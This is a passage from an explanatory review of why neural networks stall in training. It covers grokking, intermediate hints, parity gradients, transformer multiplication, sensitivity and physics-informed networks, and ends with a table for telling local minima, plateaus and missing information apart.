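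Other researchers think the networks are moving slowly rather than trapped behind a barrier. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, measured how far a transformer's weights moved over 20-epoch intervals. The distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs and approached 0.0001 by the end of training. Randomly swapping 1 percent of the weights within each layer whenever the path became nearly straight greatly shortened the delay before the network generalised, and strong random noise had a similar effect. Chan and colleagues interpret this as speeding up a slow-moving network, although disruption would also be expected to help a trapped one.

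*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the network takes a random walk among solutions with equal training loss, from narrow ravines into a wide valley. A random walk needs about $n^2$ steps to cover a distance of $n$, which fits the run by Power and colleagues, in which the network memorised in a thousand steps and generalised in a million. But a random walk would not produce the steady fall in restricted loss before the network generalises.

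Competition between algorithms also appears in studies of in-context learning, where a model works out an answer from examples in its input instead of recalling it from its weights. Varma and colleagues describe work by Singh and others in which transformers first learned to use the context. Models trained without weight decay later switched to recalling stored answers, but in-context learning remained strong when weight decay was used. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency explains this too, since using the context is the more general method, but they did not test the idea.

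## Tasks learned only with intermediate targets or hints

Networks that memorise sums often learn to add if training continues. On some other tasks, training stalls for as long as researchers are willing to wait, but the same network succeeds once it gets help with the intermediate steps, such as extra labels, a written-out calculation or a series of easier tasks. Such hints could help a network that was stuck in a bad minimum, but they would also help one that was on a plateau or one whose data did not determine the right rule, so their success does not show why training stalled.

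Yoshua Bengio built a theory on such failures in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012). He proposes that brains, like networks, learn through small changes that reduce an error, so they can get stuck too. Abstract concepts are the hardest to learn, because they combine several levels of simpler concepts and a learner is unlikely to find the right levels by chance. Other people can help by naming the simpler concepts, and a culture can pass on combinations of ideas that nobody would find alone.

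Bengio uses the term "effective local minimum" for a point where training makes no visible progress, whether because the learner is near a true local minimum or because its method can't find a way down in a reasonable time. Bengio also measures error on future examples, which is close to Gokhale's fallibility. If every training example is new, gradient descent lowers this error directly, which removes the gap between training loss and fallibility that allows a network to memorise sums.

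The argument about networks is much easier to test than the argument about brains, which rests mainly on the assumption that connections between neurons change only gradually.

### Three shapes in a picture

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a task that combines two easy ones. Each black-and-white image contains three Tetris-like shapes, rotated and drawn in one of two sizes. The network has to decide whether all three are the same shape. If every shape is equally common in matching and non-matching images, recognising only one of the three doesn't help.

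The lower part of the network processes each of 64 image patches separately, and the upper part combines the results. With hints, the lower part first learned to identify the shape in each patch or label the patch as empty. The upper part then learned to produce the final answer. Without hints, both parts trained together on the final answer alone. The table shows the error rate on new images, where guessing gives 50 percent.

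| Training images | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 80,000 | 12.4% | 0.01% |

A larger network without hints reached 6.7 percent with 80,000 images. Each half of the task was easy by itself. The lower part learned the shapes in one pass through 40,000 images, and a small network that received the names of the shapes as input soon learned to answer the final question perfectly.

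However, all three networks in the table that were trained without hints got every training image right, so they were not in a bad minimum of the training loss. Like the memorised table of sums, their solutions fit the training examples but failed on others. Training on more images helped.

Training on a stream of new images is a better test for an obstacle, because memorising doesn't help when no image appears twice. One network still got 27.5 percent of new images wrong after about a million images. Another, which lacked a step that keeps the signals between the two parts at a steady size, did no better than chance after 1.6 million. But the first run lasted only about 10,500 steps of 100 images each, so that network might just have been learning slowly.

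Gülçehre and Bengio also gave a network hints for a single pass through 40,000 images and then trained it on the final answer alone. Its error on new images was 39 percent when the hints stopped and zero by the 18th pass without them. The same network did worse when it trained without hints from the start, even after 61 passes. So the hints only had to provide a better starting point, from which training on the ordinary loss reached the solution. They could have done this by moving the network into a better basin or by moving it past a plateau.

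Gülçehre and Bengio leave the cause open and ask whether a network without hints would succeed with more time. Researchers at Apple later solved the task completely with a generic model, so hints weren't strictly necessary. On a harder version that they created, the best standard image networks reached 79 percent accuracy, while a model they designed for it reached 100 percent, so changing the architecture can help in a similar way to hints.

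### Parity and the missing signal

Furman and colleagues showed that a network without bad minima can still fail to learn parity (whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones). In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah calculated how little information the gradient contains about which bits matter.

Write $p(x)$ for the network's output and $h(x)$ for the right answer, which is 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

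$$\nabla F_h=\mathbb E_x\big[p(x)\,\nabla p(x)\big]-\mathbb E_x\big[h(x)\,\nabla p(x)\big]$$

Only the last term depends on the target. For each weight, it is the correlation between the target and a fixed function of the input. With $d$ bits there are $2^d$ possible parities, all uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of their correlations with any fixed function add up to no more than that function's average square. The parities have to share this total, so the variance of the gradient across targets satisfies

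$$\operatorname{Var}_h(\nabla F_h)\le\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where $G^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $\nabla p(x)$. For 30 bits, the variance is at most about a billionth of $G^2$. A batch of $B$ examples adds random error with a variance of roughly $G^2/B$, so it would take a batch of about a billion examples to make the signal as strong as the noise.

The bound applies at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't avoid it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that networks with ten hidden units per bit did no better than guessing on inputs of around 30 bits, although 1.5 units per bit are enough to represent any parity function. They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients, not local minima or saddle points.

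The bound concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, so it does not rule out learning from the gradients of individual examples, which can contain information that disappears in the average. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from certain starting weights. These weights do not depend on the parity to be learned, but they are carefully constructed, unlike ordinary random starting weights.

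Intermediate labels restore the training signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks to predict the parity of the slopes in sets of $k$ pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down. Networks that also received the slope of each line learned much faster than networks that received only the parity. For larger $k$, the networks that received only the parity made no progress in 20,000 training steps, while the others trained for only 2,500.

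Suppose a network reads each of four lines correctly 60 percent of the time, independently. Its final answer is then right 50.08 percent of the time. If its accuracy on one line rises to 70 percent, the final answer is right 50.16 percent of the time, a gain that is almost impossible to detect. A label for that line would show the full ten-percentage-point improvement.

### Progress under a flat loss

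Parity is much easier to learn when it depends on only a few bits. There are about two billion parities on 31 bits, but only 31,465 that involve exactly four of them. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of as many as 30. Every kind could learn them within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. In most cases the error barely changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

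Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this is not a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. In a random search, success is as likely on the first try as on any later one, yet none of their million runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times to succeed, even when they trained on different examples.

The networks were following a small gradient. For example, suppose a single unit has equal weights on 31 bits, each coded as 1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of them. The gradient for a weight depends on the label multiplied by that weight's bit. If the bit is one of the four, its square is 1, which leaves the product of the other three. Otherwise, the result is a product of five bits. The unit is active when most of the bits are 1, and its activity correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits.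 The gradients therefore have magnitudes of about 0.0025 for the four relevant weights and 0.0003 for the rest. About 100,000 examples are enough to detect the difference.

Each step therefore favours the relevant weights a little. Barak and colleagues showed this by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. That change grew steadily while the loss was flat, and behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise.

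They also analysed a simplified network that shows why the error stays flat for so long. It splits the bits into $k$ groups, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. Each group contains one relevant bit, and all weights start at 1. The gradient for a relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so with four groups and very small steps each grows as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^3,\qquad t=\frac12\Big(1-\frac1{w^2}\Big)$$

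All the growth happens before $t=\tfrac12$. With 100 bits per group, the relevant weight competes with 99 others that stay at 1. When it reaches 5, 96 percent of that time has passed, and the network still gets about 49 percent of answers wrong. Nearly all the visible improvement comes in the remaining 4 percent.

Training longer is the right remedy for such a plateau only when few bits are relevant. The number of steps needed grows roughly as a power of the total number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. When 16 of 30 bits are relevant, there are 145 million possible sets of relevant bits, too many for longer training to work.

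*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solves this case with a curriculum. The parity of 16 bits can be calculated through a tree in which pairs of bits give eight parities, pairs of those give four, and so on. Training has four stages, each focused on one level of the tree. Each calculation at the first level involves only one of 435 possible pairs of bits. The method also restricts which positions the network can attend to and freezes layers once they are trained, so it requires considerable knowledge about the task.

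### Multiplication and its middle digits

Like parity, multiplying two four-digit numbers is hard for small transformers if they have to answer without writing out any steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 such problems.

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a running sum. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call those of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$. The running sum for position $k$ is

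$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+\Big\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\Big\rfloor$$

The last digit of each running sum $\hat c_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next sum. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, 10 and 4, which gives 408. The middle digits are the hardest. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right depends directly on four digit products and, through the carry, on six earlier ones.

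| Training method | Layers | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Problems and answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Running sums as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

The networks in the first two rows got about 80 percent of individual digits right. They quickly learned the first two digits of the answer and the last one, and then the third. The two-layer network never learned the remaining four, even after 60 passes through the data. It also failed on its training problems, so it had not memorised them, as the networks with the Tetris-like shapes had.

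Training for the network in the third row began with the written calculation included and removed eight symbols of it on each pass, until only the problem and answer remained. The network learned to compute products of pairs of digits in its first layer, store them at earlier positions and retrieve the ones it needed in its second layer. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not depend properly on earlier digits that should have affected them.

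For the last row, Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two parts of the second layer and added its error in predicting $\hat c_k$ to the loss. The network then learned all the digits without being shown a written calculation.

They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks these long-range connections. It is well established that the connections are missing, but not that training is stuck in a local optimum. The loss on the middle digits stayed flat while those digits still produced gradients, which would also happen on a plateau with a weak gradient. The success of the running sums doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because adding them changes the loss and would provide a useful slope in both cases.

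Later work shows that networks can learn multiplication without intermediate targets. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer with 4.8 million weights got 1 percent of four-digit products right when the digits were written next to each other. With spaces between the digits, it got 89 percent right, and nearly all its remaining errors at the end of training were off by one. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how the task is presented. The spaces may help by giving the network more positions in which to store partial results.

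Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the long-range connections are not part of multiplication. If the products of pairs of binary digits are laid out on a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A model with 321 weights learned the rule from numbers of up to six bits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits without error in every test. But this model trained on single steps of the calculation, with the correct next step as its target, so we can't tell whether the better layout or the very detailed intermediate targets prevented training from stalling. Wei also cites work in which a careful combination of standard training techniques raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 percent.

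Intermediate steps help only if they cover the hard part of the task. The tiny transformers in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) learned to split problems such as 983 × 43 into simple products such as 900 × 40, and they got these products right. But they then had to add as many as nine numbers in one step, without writing out partial sums, and they solved 0.0 percent of complete problems.

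### Solutions that small changes destroy

The gradient calculation explains why an unknown parity is hard to learn, but not why the parity of all the bits is hard for transformers to learn, since that task has only one possible target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn it.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces transformers' difficulty with functions like parity to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. The parity of $n$ bits has sensitivity $n$, because flipping any bit changes it. The sensitivity of the majority function grows only as $\sqrt n$, and that of a function that returns the first bit is 1.

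A transformer's attention averages over positions, so one bit among $n$ usually has an effect of about $1/n$. To make the output depend on every bit, the network has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides the signals by their spread, so a spread of 0.001 multiplies differences by 1,000. But if a small random change in the weights raises the spread to 0.01, this factor falls to 100 and the output stops responding properly to single bits.

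Hahn and Rofin prove that this problem is unavoidable for long inputs. Let $\Delta$ be a random change of size $\rho$ in the weights of a transformer $T_\theta$ whose outputs are 1 or −1, and let $s_n$ be the sensitivity of the function it computes. Then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb E\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n}{n}-\text{a term that is tiny for wide networks}$$

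For parity, $s_n/n=1$. An average squared change of 1 is equivalent to the output falling from ±1 to 0, which gives no information about the answer. So any change in the weights, however small, ruins the network's answers on long enough inputs. For the majority function, $s_n/n$ shrinks to zero, and the theorem does not imply this.

In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became steadily sharper as the inputs grew, while those for less sensitive functions were flatter by orders of magnitude. With 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero. When the network instead output the parity after each bit, every step depended on only two values, and the solutions stayed flat even at lengths of around 300.

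Of the results here, this one comes closest to Gokhale's statement that small changes will necessarily make predictions worse. But Gokhale was describing a poor algorithm whose neighbours are all worse, whereas Hahn and Rofin describe the correct one. Their solution is like a narrow hole in a wide plain. Training has trouble finding it and may also have trouble staying in it, since a large learning rate makes sharp minima unstable. The theorem does not show that networks that have failed to find it are surrounded by higher loss.

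The theorem also has limits, which Hahn and Rofin acknowledge. It concerns very long inputs, and it covers encoders (transformers in which each position can attend to all the others) rather than the decoders used for most language models. It describes the loss landscape without proving how training behaves on it.

Sensitivity also affects what a network learns from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of a random function of ten bits. The transformers learned a less sensitive function than the true one, and such functions had flatter solutions. A network can therefore fit its training data and still learn the wrong rule, without getting stuck during training.

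### A physics problem with no barrier

Engineers and scientists use physics-informed neural networks to solve equations. Such a network learns to satisfy a known equation at chosen points rather than to match recorded answers, and its loss measures how badly it violates the equation at those points. These networks often fail on difficult equations, and researchers have suspected that training gets stuck in local minima.

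Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, tested this directly on an equation for a pattern moving at constant speed. At a speed of 40, a network trained with L-BFGS reached a low training loss but gave a physically wrong solution. A different method, which gradually increases the penalty for violating the equation, reached a much lower loss and the right solution. The researchers then joined the two networks with a curved path like those Garipov and colleagues used. The training loss showed no barrier along the path, although the errors at its two ends were very different.

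The failed network therefore could have reached the correct solution without its loss increasing along the way. Training had stopped too early, at a loss that looked low but still allowed large errors in the answer. This is good evidence that the network was not trapped, but it covers only one pair of networks and one equation.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also suggest that physics-informed networks are often trapped in spurious minima, because the loss around them curves very steeply in some directions. The loss could still decrease in other directions, so the path is better evidence. In a harder problem with chemical reactions, they found the opposite combination of little curvature and a high training loss. About 37 percent of the curvatures were negative, so that network was not at a minimum either. They describe the region as a plateau with too little gradient to guide training.

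A curriculum that started at a low speed and raised it by 0.05 every 2,000 iterations helped with the moving pattern. Harder problems became trainable, and training needed fewer points at which to check the equation. But the curriculum ran for 140 times as many iterations as the ordinary L-BFGS runs, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

### Telling a minimum, a plateau and missing information apart

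Success with intermediate labels is poor evidence of why a network failed to learn a task without them. The labels can give the loss a downward slope where it had a local minimum, strengthen the gradient on a plateau, or supply information missing from the original data. Identifying the cause requires examining the failed network before changing its training.

| Cause | Training loss | What else to look for | Suitable remedy |
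|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local minimum | above the best known | no downward curvature, and a rise on every path found to a better network | more units, restarts or noise |
| Plateau with hidden progress | above the best known | internal measures that keep improving | more time, larger batches |
| Plateau with almost no signal | above the best known | weights that move much as they do with random labels | intermediate steps, a curriculum or a new input format |
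| Missing information | as low as that of a network with the right rule | large errors on new examples | more or different data, or a penalty that favours the right rule |

Training loss is the first thing to check, but one needs to know how low it can go. A network trained with hints can provide a comparison for one trained without them. After training the first network a little longer on the original loss, with the hints removed, one can compare the two networks' losses on the same examples. If the losses match, the training data doesn't distinguish the two solutions, and more training on the same loss may not help. This happened with the Tetris-like shapes, where networks trained with and without hints both classified all 40,000 training images correctly. It also happens when a classifier relies on a planted box and every training image has one.

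If the failed network has a clearly higher training loss, the next step is to look for a way to lower it. A direction of downward curvature would show that the network is not at a minimum, as would a path to the better network along which the loss falls from the start. A path along which the loss is flat at first is less conclusive, since even the dead unit described earlier has one. If the search finds only paths along which the loss rises, a lower path may still exist.

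When the loss plateaus, it matters whether training is still making hidden progress. Barak and colleagues detected such progress in the movement of the weights, and Nanda and colleagues detected it in the part of the network that did the general calculation. When nobody knows what to look for inside a network, one can train a second copy on randomly shuffled labels. If the weights of both copies move in much the same way, the real labels are providing little usable signal. Larger batches may then reveal a signal. If those batches would need a billion examples, as with 30-bit parity, the only practical option is to change the task or its targets.

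The multiplication networks are good candidates for these checks because the failed network and the one trained with written steps have the same two-layer architecture, and both can be scored on the same problems without any steps shown. Bai and colleagues don't report the curvature at the failed solution or the loss along a path between the two networks, so the local optimum they describe could be a plateau.
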